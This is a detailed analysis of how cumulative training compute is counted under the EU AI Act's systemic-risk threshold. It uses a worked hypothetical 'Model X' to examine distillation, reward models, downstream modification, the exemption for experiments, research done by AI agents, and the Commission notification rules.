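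A better argument for treating the student in the example as new rests on the Commission's definition of a large pre-training run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities. Training a student from scratch on 10 trillion tokens fits that definition, so the student has its own pre-training run and its own lifecycle. The AI Office's draft stated that another large pre-training run by the same company produces a distinct model. The Commission dropped that sentence from the final text but kept the pre-training run as the start of the lifecycle. It also calls the parts of a lifecycle "stages", a word that does not naturally describe two models sold at the same time.

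A student made from Model X's remaining parameters would be much harder to call a new model. On this view, where the student's parameters come from determines both which model it belongs to and whether the teacher's training compute counts.

The exemption applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This plausibly covers a developer that trains a copy of its model to specialise in maths, has the copy write solutions, and trains the original on them. The copy's extra training would be exempt as the training of a teacher. A provider still can't distil a model into itself and leave out its pre-training, as a literal reading would allow, because the annex always includes compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

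Even this narrower reading could decide whether Model X crosses the threshold. Its reinforcement learning took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, including rollouts. Suppose the provider had instead done all of it on a copy, then had the copy write 0.5 trillion tokens and trained the original on those. Only generating the tokens (2 × 10^23) and training the original on them (6 × 10^23) would count in place of the reinforcement learning, bringing Model X's total to 9.6 × 10^24. The provider would have used more compute but ended up below the threshold. A regulator could answer that the copy was merely a stage in developing the same model, so its training counts. Section 2.2 supports that answer, but the wording of the exemption supports the provider.

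### Reward models and the Tülu case

Auxiliary models, such as reward models, help to train another model without becoming part of it, and the annex exempts the compute used to train them. The exempt amount is often tiny. If the developer of Model X made a reward model by fine-tuning a copy of Model X on 10 billion tokens of ranked answers, that would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.1% of the threshold. The exempt amount is much larger when the reward model starts from some other large model, because that model's pre-training is also excluded.

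Erben and colleagues explain that such training would be difficult to count because, even if every developer disclosed everything, nobody could say how much of an auxiliary model's training had improved the main model's data. If an experiment showed that an auxiliary model raised the main model's scores, there would still be no accepted way to convert that gain into a share of the auxiliary model's FLOP.

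They illustrate this with the preference training of Tülu 405B. AllenAI used direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects prompts.
2. A pool of outside models and the model itself answer them.
3. Another capable model, such as GPT-4o, grades the answers for usefulness.
4. The developer pairs more useful answers with less useful ones.
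5. A frozen reference copy of the model calculates how likely it would have been to give each answer.
6. The model being trained makes the same calculation, and training shifts its probabilities toward the better answer in each pair.

The experts count the compute behind the products of these steps only if another developer could not use those products. Anyone could train a different model on the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, so the experts leave out the compute behind them. They count the compute behind the probabilities from steps 5 and 6 because those are useful only for training this model.

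The Commission's synthetic-data rule would also count the compute used to write the answers if the developer kept them private. In this case the disagreement makes very little difference to the total. Even if Tülu had written all of the roughly 150 million tokens used in this training, generating them would have taken only about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The two approaches also differ when the main model and its helper learn from each other. In a generative adversarial network, one model might produce images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both, because neither could have developed in the same way alone. Under the Commission's exemption, the second model's training need not count if that model is merely auxiliary. Erben and colleagues' reasoning would also favour counting value functions,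 which learn from the current model's rollouts, but the Commission exempts them by name.

### When another company modifies the model

The compute a provider uses to fine-tune its own model counts toward that model's total. Under Section 3.2 of the guidelines, another company that modifies the model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

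For Model X, a third of the original training compute is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company would have to fine-tune it on roughly 3 trillion tokens to reach that figure. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original total and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise.

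Law firms give the one-third threshold different weight. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and one third as a rule of thumb, while Freshfields writes that a significant change "is assumed" above a third. The European Commission's FAQ comes closer to a fixed rule, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. The guidelines support CMS's reading because their one-third criterion is only indicative, so it can't replace the test of significant change.

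It can also be unclear who modified a model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them its weights. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often make the original provider responsible.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 safety duties.

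The Commission justifies the rule partly by analogy with ordinary products, since EU guidance treats a modified product as new only if the changes are important. It expects a modification above one third to change the model enough that regulators and other companies need new documentation, and to use enough data to raise new copyright questions. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification that large will change the risks.

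The limit is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP with Model X but only a tenth of that with a 20-billion-parameter model. A single limit in FLOP would treat these modifications differently, although both use the same data. For a dense model, the one-third limit corresponds to training on roughly a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

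### Objections to the one-third rule

A relative limit becomes very high for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and one third of that is about 1.7 × 10^26. Another company could use 10^26 FLOP, ten times the systemic-risk threshold, to modify such a model without meeting the criterion. Under the AI Office's draft, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have been enough to meet it for any systemic-risk model.

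A modifier that knows the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train has a limit fifty times higher than one that can't find out and has to use the fallback figure. If the original provider keeps its training compute secret, its customers could therefore have extra legal duties. A modifier might rely on an outside estimate, but the Commission doesn't explain how reliable an estimate has to be.

The draft also contained a safeguard that the Commission removed. It applied if the original was not a systemic-risk model and the modifier could be expected to know how much compute had been used to train it. The AI Office would then have added that compute to the compute used for the modification, and a total above 10^25 FLOP would have made the modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model.

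Without that rule, a model can cross the threshold while nobody has systemic-risk duties for it. Suppose the developer of Model X had released it before reinforcement learning, at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company had then added 2 × 10^24. The total would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, but the modification would use less than a third of the original model's compute, and the original provider would still be below 10^25. This gap exists when the original model used between about 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could try to close it in a particular case by finding that the modification was a significant change.

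Repeated modifications create a similar problem. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a modifier must add up the compute used, and advises companies to keep a running total. Three updates to Model X of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each would pass the one-third mark together but not separately. It is even less clear whether to combine the updates when each comes from a different company.

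A more basic objection is that compute is a weak measure of how much a modification changes a model. Erben and colleagues warn that preference training and similar techniques can greatly improve specific capabilities relevant to systemic risk while using very little compute. Another study in the same collection covers classifying modified models by changes in behaviour. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but also asks for an option based on capabilities. Small companies would find capability tests harder to apply, and the submission concedes that relying fully on benchmarks would not yet give legal certainty.

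Most modifications fall far below one third, and responsibility for them is uncertain. CMS considers such a modifier the provider of only its own AI system, while the original provider keeps the duties for the model. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying the same but finds the result awkward, because fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks. The original provider may not know about these changes, and the Act doesn't require modifiers to report them.

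Orrick also suggests an exception to the one-third rule, under which a company that markets the modified model under its own name would become the provider. Section 3.2 of the guidelines contains no such exception, and applying it broadly would leave the rule with little effect because companies often rename the models they fine-tune.

Orrick recommends that providers use contracts to require reports on modifications, obtain audit rights and limit what licensees may change. This is difficult for open-source developers because, to keep their exemptions under the Act, they must let anyone modify the model freely, and the guidelines allow only proportionate, safety-related limits on its use.

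## Why do experiments and discarded research runs fall outside the total?

Before a developer starts a run like Model X's pre-training, its researchers usually train many smaller models to find out which designs, data and settings work best. Some of these trials are ablations, which remove one ingredient of the training method to measure how much it matters. Experiment compute is the compute spent on these trials and on other research whose trained parameters do not end up in the released model. It would count under the Commission's general rule because it makes the released model better, but an exception in Annex A.1 of the guidelines excludes most of it.

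### The wording of the exception

The European Commission lets providers leave out compute that improves a model's capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its two examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards.

An experiment falls outside the total if the only thing that passes from it to the released model is what people learnt. If the developer also reuses the experiment's weights or trains on text the experiment produced, the rules on reused weights and synthetic data apply. The exception has no size limit, so a research project that takes 10^25 FLOP is as exempt as one that takes 10^20. It also covers successful research, as in the first example.

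A footnote in Section 2.2 of the guidelines is consistent with this exception. The Commission defines the large pre-training run, which starts a model's lifecycle, as one that may follow "smaller experimental training runs", so those smaller runs come before the lifecycle. However, the footnote can't establish the exclusion by itself. It concerns when the safety duties start, and the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data counts even if the developer generates the data before the large run. The exception also covers experiments after pre-training, such as those for choosing a reinforcement learning method, because it doesn't depend on when an experiment takes place.

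Erben and colleagues had recommended ignoring "discarded branches", which are runs that test an idea or check how a method scales but don't contribute to the final model's parameters. They see such runs as advancing the field in general, much as earlier published work does. The *Issue Brief* (2024) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same recommendation on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from those branches. Erben and colleagues built their guidance on the Forum's, so the two recommendations are not independent. AI companies also have an obvious interest in a narrow count, so the reasons for the exclusion matter more than the agreement.

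### Do the reasons for the exception hold up?

The Commission gives no reason for the exception. One argument for it is that the total is meant to indicate what a particular model can do, and the evidence that compute indicates this comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute of its own training run. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute predicted text better. The compute figures in that comparison exclude the developers' experiments.

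If the developer of Model X used 3 × 10^25 FLOP for experiments, counting that compute would raise the total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.7 times as much. In the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the error in predicting text falls roughly with the 0.05 power of compute, so the law would predict an error about 6% lower at the higher total, even though Model X itself would be unchanged.

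The argument is sound for a fixed training method, which scaling laws assume, but many experiments aim to improve the method. If the developer discovered a technique that halved the compute needed, Model X would perform like a model trained with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the old method. The total doesn't reflect this gain, which is part of the wider problem of algorithmic progress. Counting the experiments wouldn't fix that, because there is no known way to convert research compute into an estimate of how much the method improved. The useful discovery might have taken 10^22 FLOP, while ideas that failed used 10^25.

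Scaling laws also don't explain why the Commission excluded experiments and discarded research runs from the total. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the Act. The total now includes compute that the original scaling laws never covered, such as the compute used to generate synthetic samples that are later discarded, so the absence of experiments from those laws is not a sufficient reason to exclude them.

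Experiments and discarded runs are also excluded because developers apply the lessons to many models. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to find a better mixture of code and ordinary text, and then trains five models on that mixture. Adding the full amount to each model's total would count the same work five times. An equal split would give each model 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but the developer may not know when it releases the first model that four more will follow. It could also divide the compute by model size or expected revenue, and no principle favours one method over the others.

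That is a good reason to leave out general research. It is a weaker reason to leave out small-scale tests of the settings for one particular run, because that compute clearly belongs to one model. The Commission also accepts a similar problem elsewhere. When several models train on the same private synthetic dataset, each model's total appears to include all the compute used to generate the data.

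The best argument for excluding experiments is that a total meant to indicate capability shouldn't depend on who made the discoveries. Suppose a second company reads a paper on how to train Model X and builds an equally capable model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If experiments counted, the first company would report 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 1.1 × 10^25.

Such imitation is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much compute it saves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, argue that companies that trail the leaders should be able to skip much of the costly exploration. They studied OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research and development budget on final training runs than OpenAI did, which fits their argument, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. They call the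 evidence inconclusive.

The final argument for excluding research is weak. It is that research is hard to forecast, while providers have to estimate the total before pre-training begins. But the experiments that prepare for the run are mostly over by then, and the developer should have records of the chips used. Only later experiments need a forecast. The number of rollouts in reinforcement learning is just as uncertain at that stage, yet rollouts probably count toward the total.

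How complete the count needs to be also depends on what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, recommend using compute to detect models that may be risky and then examining those models more closely, for example with evaluations. A first filter has to be easy to apply. A provider can work out most of the narrow total from one model's training records, but a wider total would depend on disputed ways of dividing up research. The filter will miss some capable models, but the Act lets the Commission classify those on other grounds.

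### Could recital 111 include research?

Critics of the exception have a legal argument based on the wording of recital 111. A search for the best settings for Model X is clearly intended to enhance the model's capabilities, and the recital does not require the improvement to come through weights or training data. The Commission also acknowledges in the exception that experiments can improve a model's capabilities.

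Article 51(2) covers computation used for a model's own training, and an experiment usually trains a different model, which the developer then discards. The recital's three examples also suggest a narrower reading, because each either updates the model or supplies its training data. The Commission's narrower reading is therefore more natural for general research, though the wording could support either reading for a rehearsal of a single run.

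The Court of Justice could still adopt the wider reading. Until then, a provider that follows the guidelines and leaves out its experiments runs little risk. Providers are also the most likely to challenge a classification in court, and they would gain nothing by arguing for a higher total, so the question could stay open for a long time.

### How much compute do experiments use?

A more practical objection is that the exception may exclude more compute than the total counts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs for the models it released.

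The $5 billion is based on press reports about documents OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and another $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the research spending incurred in 2024 at $2 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion, and the final runs' share would fall from 10% to about 8%. If OpenAI had not spread the cost, the share would be 12.5%.

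Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from models that OpenAI released or announced between about the second quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025, because models come out some time after their training. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 would give about $370 million, most of the $500 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. Its range for GPT-4o, for example, was 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

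These figures are rough. The investor documents contained projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes the spending numbers as quite uncertain. But the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the spending doesn't require precise figures, because those runs would have had to cost five times Epoch AI's estimate to reach half of the $5 billion.

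Denain and Wu later repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research and development compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP used in the companies' final training runs and converted it into dollars, using ranges for chip prices and utilisation.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share of spending | Final runs' share of FLOP if other work had half their utilisation |
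|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 18% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 37% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 22% |

Denain and Wu emphasise that their shares measure money, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting time, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. The last column is a simple calculation of how much this matters. Even at half the utilisation of final runs, other work would account for most of the FLOP at all three companies. At OpenAI, the two amounts would be equal only if utilisation for other work were about a tenth of that for final runs.

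MiniMax's figure is the least certain. Much of it comes from Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That estimate is low because it excludes the cost of training the Hailuo models but still includes the cost of the research behind them. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the same FLOP and therefore the final runs' share.

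The remaining compute includes experiments, basic research and models that the companies never released, but also synthetic data generation, which counts under the Act if the data stays private. The 90% of OpenAI's spending outside the final runs is therefore closer to an upper limit on its exempt share than to an estimate of it.

There is no comparable breakdown for 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but refers back to the 2024 estimate for the split between research and final runs. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would eventually use 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for generating synthetic data, and a smaller share for training runs than for experiments.

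The 3 × 10^25 FLOP of experiments in the Model X example is therefore a realistic share of the project's compute. None of it counts, so the reported total of 1.1 × 10^25 would be about 27% of the compute the developer used. If the developer had stopped before reinforcement learning, the total would have been 8.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, even though the whole project would have used almost four times the threshold.

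Including experiments would make the total a better measure of a company's effort, but it would also change which models reach the threshold. If a model had the same ratio of experiments to training as Model X, a total of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP under the present rules would become 10^25 under the wider count. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep the same models in the class, and no single adjustment would suit every company because this ratio differs between them.

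### Abandoned and restarted runs

The exception is easy to apply to a small trial that ends in a research memo, but harder to apply to a full-scale run that the developer intended to release.

Suppose the developer of Model X had first trained a different design, with 200 billion parameters, on 5 trillion tokens and abandoned it because the results were disappointing. That run would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer then started again from random parameters and kept only the knowledge of what went wrong, the exception's wording covers the whole abandoned run. This is an inference, because neither of the Commission's examples is a failed production run and the footnote mentions only "smaller" ones. But it is fairly safe, because the exception has no size limit and both Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded branches.

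The run stays exempt only if the developer reuses nothing from it except the lessons learned. If the developer averaged the abandoned model's weights into a later model, for example, the 6 × 10^24 FLOP would count toward the later model's total. The exemption depends on what the run contributed, so a developer can't exempt a run merely by calling it an experiment.

Restarts raise a similar problem within a single run. A model's error sometimes jumps suddenly during training. Engineers then restart from an earlier checkpoint, often skipping the data that seemed to cause the jump. Google reported doing this about 20 times while training its PaLM model in 2022.

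Suppose Model X's training had gone wrong after 4 trillion tokens and the engineers had returned to the checkpoint at 3.5 trillion. The compute up to that checkpoint counts, because its weights are part of the final model. The engineers discarded the updates from the next 0.5 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines don't mention restarts, but the Commission's rule on parameter updates concerns updates "in the model", and these updates are no longer in it. The discarded stretch therefore appears to be exempt if the engineers used it only to learn what had gone wrong.

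If a chip failure wipes out two hours of training, the lost work shouldn't count under the general rule, because it contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. A provider that calculates compute from GPU-hours has to subtract the lost work, since the chips ran the whole time. A provider that calculates it from tokens should use the 7 trillion that led to the final model, not the 7.5 trillion that the chips processed.

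### Experiments that become part of the model

A developer can also keep a trial run that goes well. Suppose the developer of Model X starts 20 trial runs of the full-sized model with different settings. Each run trains on 100 billion tokens and takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then continues the best run to a total of 7 trillion tokens.

The compute for the chosen trial clearly counts, because its weights became Model X. It is already included in the 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. The other 19 runs together took 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it is less clear whether they count. A regulator could argue that choosing the best of 20 partly trained models is like choosing the best synthetic samples, where the compute used to generate the discarded samples also counts.

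The better reading is that the 19 runs don't count. The Commission expressly includes discarded samples, but its rule on reused weights covers only the training of weights that go into the model. If researchers compared the runs and chose between them, the discarded runs contributed only what the researchers learnt from them. Erben and colleagues would also exclude them, as discarded branches. Counting the runs would add 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP to Model X's 8.8 × 10^24 before reinforcement learning, bringing it to 1.11 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold.

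A developer often can't know in advance which experiment it will keep, so it needs compute records for any experiment whose weights it might use later, even though most of those records will never affect a total.

### Automated searches

Developers often let software choose settings. A search program might train hundreds of small models with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the parameters, or with different proportions of code, books and web pages. It then passes the best combination to the large run. If no one studies the results, it is hard to say that the search helped "only through lessons learnt by humans".

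On a literal reading, the exception then doesn't apply, and the general rule includes the search for training settings because it contributed to the model's capabilities. The AI Office's draft had excluded this search by name, but the final text doesn't mention it. A provider could reply that the search produces only a few numbers, which an engineer can read and approve, and that this is a lesson in the ordinary sense. The answers to the experts' two questions also support exclusion, because the search neither updates the final model's parameters nor creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

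Whether the search counts seldom affects the total much. A search with 500 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens, would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the threshold. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take more than 8,000 such models. A search with much larger models could matter, though, and so could one that continues while Model X trains. If software keeps changing the data mixture in response to Model X's own mistakes, the process is a form of active learning, which the experts would count.

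### Research by AI agents

The exception is most uncertain when AI agents do the research. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. A group of agents could propose a training method, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and change the recipe for the next large run. If no person understood why the recipe had changed, the lessons would not have been "learnt by humans".

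Suppose agents designed and interpreted two thirds of Model X's experiments, accounting for 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and applied the results without human involvement. If the exception didn't apply and the experiments improved the model, its total would rise from 1.1 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The agents' own forward passes would also seem to count under the general rule. Using a model with 200 billion parameters to process 1 trillion tokens would add another 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

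The exception has two plausible readings. The literal reading takes "humans" to exclude AI systems, so a lesson that only an AI system learnt falls under the general rule. The word "only" could make this reading stricter. If an agent reports an experiment's findings to a researcher but also uses them to adjust the next run, the exception might not apply, because the experiment has also helped in a way that doesn't involve a human.

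On the other reading, the Commission was distinguishing knowledge from the weights and data that go directly into a model, and it mentioned humans because they did the learning in 2025. Most of the reasons for the exception support this reading. Whether a human or an AI learns a lesson, it can serve many models and competitors can copy it as easily. It would also be odd if two identical models had different totals because one company had automated more of its research.

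The literal reading fits the text better, but the broader one fits its apparent purpose. The guidelines don't specify which one applies. A provider near the threshold would be wise to calculate the total both ways, because the Commission could defend the literal reading by citing its own wording.

That reading would be difficult to enforce. A company could have an employee read a summary of each experiment and approve the next step, then claim that a human had learnt the lesson. A regulator would need to know whether the employee had understood the result or merely signed it off, and could not tell this from logs of the agents' work.

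Developers already describe a mixture of human and AI work. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an article from an investor's publication, reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase. It also reports that experiments that look useful go to the people who decide on the large training runs. Most experiments should still qualify for the exception under that arrangement, because people learn from the results even when Claude writes the code.

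*Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in its Claude Mythos Preview model to human research, not AI assistance. The company based this on interviews with the people involved. It acknowledged that it could not publicly substantiate the claim because the details were sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information. If a compute total ever depended on whether an advance came from human research or AI assistance, the Commission would probably have to rely on similar evidence.

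### What the total leaves hidden

Because experiments are exempt, a developer with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could have used almost any amount of compute on research. It might have copied a published method and run hardly any experiments, or used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to invent the method. An outsider also can't tell from a rising total whether a company is doing more research, since it may have moved compute from experiments into training.

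The total is equally uninformative about safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts, but red-teaming and experiments on how to make models safer generally don't. If the developer of Model X moved 10^25 FLOP from capabilities experiments to experiments on detecting deceptive behaviour, the model's total would stay the same. More safety training would raise the total just as more training in programming would.

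Public spending figures don't show how a laboratory divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Epoch AI combined OpenAI's training and research spending because it didn't know how the company distinguished between them, and its breakdown has no separate category for safety. To determine the split, a regulator would need records of how a laboratory used its chips across all its projects and an agreed way to classify work that serves both safety and capabilities.

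## When must a provider notify the Commission, and what must it report?

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". For most providers, the two weeks start when they learn that the model's cumulative training compute has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. Two weeks is the outer limit, so a provider whose estimate is ready can't wait until the period ends. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, marks no amendments to this procedure.

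### Why the duty can arise before training

The second trigger matters more in practice because developers plan large training runs in detail. According to Recital 112 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), they allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The recital also explains that early notice lets the AI Office prepare for systemic-risk models that are about to reach the market and lets providers start talking to it sooner. Early notice is especially important for open-source models, because safety measures are harder to apply once anyone can download the weights.

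In Section 2.3.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission concludes from the recital that providers should estimate the cumulative total before starting the large pre-training run, since they plan and allocate compute before then. If the estimate meets the threshold, they should notify the Commission. If it doesn't, they should closely monitor their actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notify the Commission if the forecast later meets the threshold.

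The Commission also requires less certainty than the Act seems to. Article 52(1) refers to when it becomes "known" that a model will meet the requirement. Under the guidelines, a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". The Commission gives no percentage, but a developer whose plans give it a 60% chance of crossing the threshold might well call that reasonably likely, even though it doesn't know that it will cross. Only the Act's wording is binding, but a provider that relied on it and didn't notify would have to defend that choice to the Commission, which reads the duty more broadly.

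Model X's developer plans every stage from the start, including reinforcement learning and its rollouts, so its estimate before pre-training is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It should notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate. If it waited until the running total passed 10^25, it would not notify until a little over halfway through reinforcement learning, after pre-training had finished.

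If the developer had no firm plans for reinforcement learning when pre-training began, its estimate would be 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and it would only have to keep monitoring. The two weeks would start later, when it decided on a reinforcement learning stage of more than 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount left before the threshold.

A provider that leaves rollouts out of its count gets a total of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and doesn't notify the Commission. If the Commission later decided that rollouts count, the notice would have been due before pre-training, so the provider could be months late. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, which gives the provider an easy way to ask whether rollouts count before deciding not to notify.

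The guidelines are less clear about when the safety duties begin for a model whose provider has notified early. The Commission says they apply from when the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which for Model X would be partway through reinforcement learning. But it also expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run. The guidelines don't reconcile the two. A provider that already knows its model will cross the threshold would be wise to begin complying at the start of pre-training, since some risks, such as theft of the weights, exist before the total reaches 10^25.

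### Six points at which a provider might know

Erben and colleagues tried to work out when a provider can reasonably be expected to know that it will cross the threshold. They identified six "knowledge points" in the development of a typical model. The timings are approximate because companies rarely disclose how they plan their training.

| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What the provider knows |
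|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Maximum available compute and a rough idea of the model's size |
| 2. Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count and amount of data |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings |
| 4. Commitment of pre-training resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
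| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute use |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | The final total |

Earlier notice gives the regulator more time but relies on a less certain estimate. Erben and colleagues chose the fourth point, when the provider has a high-confidence estimate but hasn't yet used most of the compute. The scaling experiments at the third point make that estimate possible, even though their own compute doesn't count toward the total.

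This choice fits the guidelines well, since the Commission also wants an estimate before the pre-training run, but it doesn't guarantee that the notice arrives before the run. If a provider commits its chips three days before training and takes the full two weeks to notify, the Commission learns about the model 11 days into training. If pre-training lasts 30 days, as for Model X, more than a third of it would be over by then.

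The fourth point also assumes a single large run with a clear beginning. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should arise when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. In the earlier example of quarterly updates to Model X, the third update crosses the threshold. If the developer had committed to a year of such updates at release, it would have known then that the total would pass 10^25, but if it approved each update separately, it would have known only when it approved the third.

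They also consider large-scale post-training of an existing model, which may leave little time between the decision and the result because the developer doesn't have to design a new architecture. In that case, they would tie the notice to the moment when it is reasonably certain that the original training and the additions together will exceed the threshold. They urged regulators to define "reasonable certainty", but the Commission's phrase "reasonably likely" is not much more precise.

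### What the notice contains

Article 52(1) asks for the information "necessary to demonstrate" that the model has met or will meet the requirement. For notices based on compute, the Commission wants two items in particular:

- the estimated amount of compute, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where precise information was unavailable.

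Model X's provider would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, explain that it used the architecture-based approach, and list its assumptions about parameters, training tokens, synthetic data and rollouts. Two significant figures imply more precision than the 30% margin for estimates allows. Rounding to two figures can also obscure that an estimate is just above the threshold. A provider with an estimate of 1.02 × 10^25 would report 1.0 × 10^25, which is exactly the threshold, and the presumption applies only above it.

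The guidelines don't expressly require a breakdown of the total, so a provider could comply with a short description that doesn't show how much of the figure came from rollouts or from synthetic data. A breakdown would help both the provider and the AI Office, because the disputed items are the ones most likely to decide a case near the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommended asking providers for much more, so that the regulator could check the calculation. Their list includes the chips assigned to each training phase, the expected utilisation and numerical precision, the dataset size, the expected hardware failure rate, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timeline with a completion date. A provider should have most of this by the fourth knowledge point. They add that the detail required should be proportionate to the risk and to what the regulator needs to verify.

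Providers submit the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform for sending documents to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it to report serious incidents. The guidelines don't explain what happens if a provider notifies the Commission and then stops training before the total reaches 10^25. The provider would presumably have to write again with the lower figure.

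### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that it shouldn't be classified as a systemic-risk model. Under Article 52(2), the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally presents no systemic risks.

The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because a model without them can't present systemic risks in the Act's sense. The provider must supply the evidence. In Section 2.3.3 of the guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished. It strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as the architecture, the number of training examples, the training techniques and the tools the model will use.

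The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notification and considers how far its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This helps Model X, which is only 10% over. A provider whose model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need much stronger evidence that the model was less capable than the most advanced ones.

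Such a case is hard to prove because the arguments must accompany the notification, which may be due before the model exists. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that providers could compare the planned model with existing ones of similar design. For Model X, such a forecast would be least reliable for reinforcement learning, the stage that takes it over the threshold. Article 52 also does not expressly allow a provider to argue its case again if the finished model turns out weaker than expected. The reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4).

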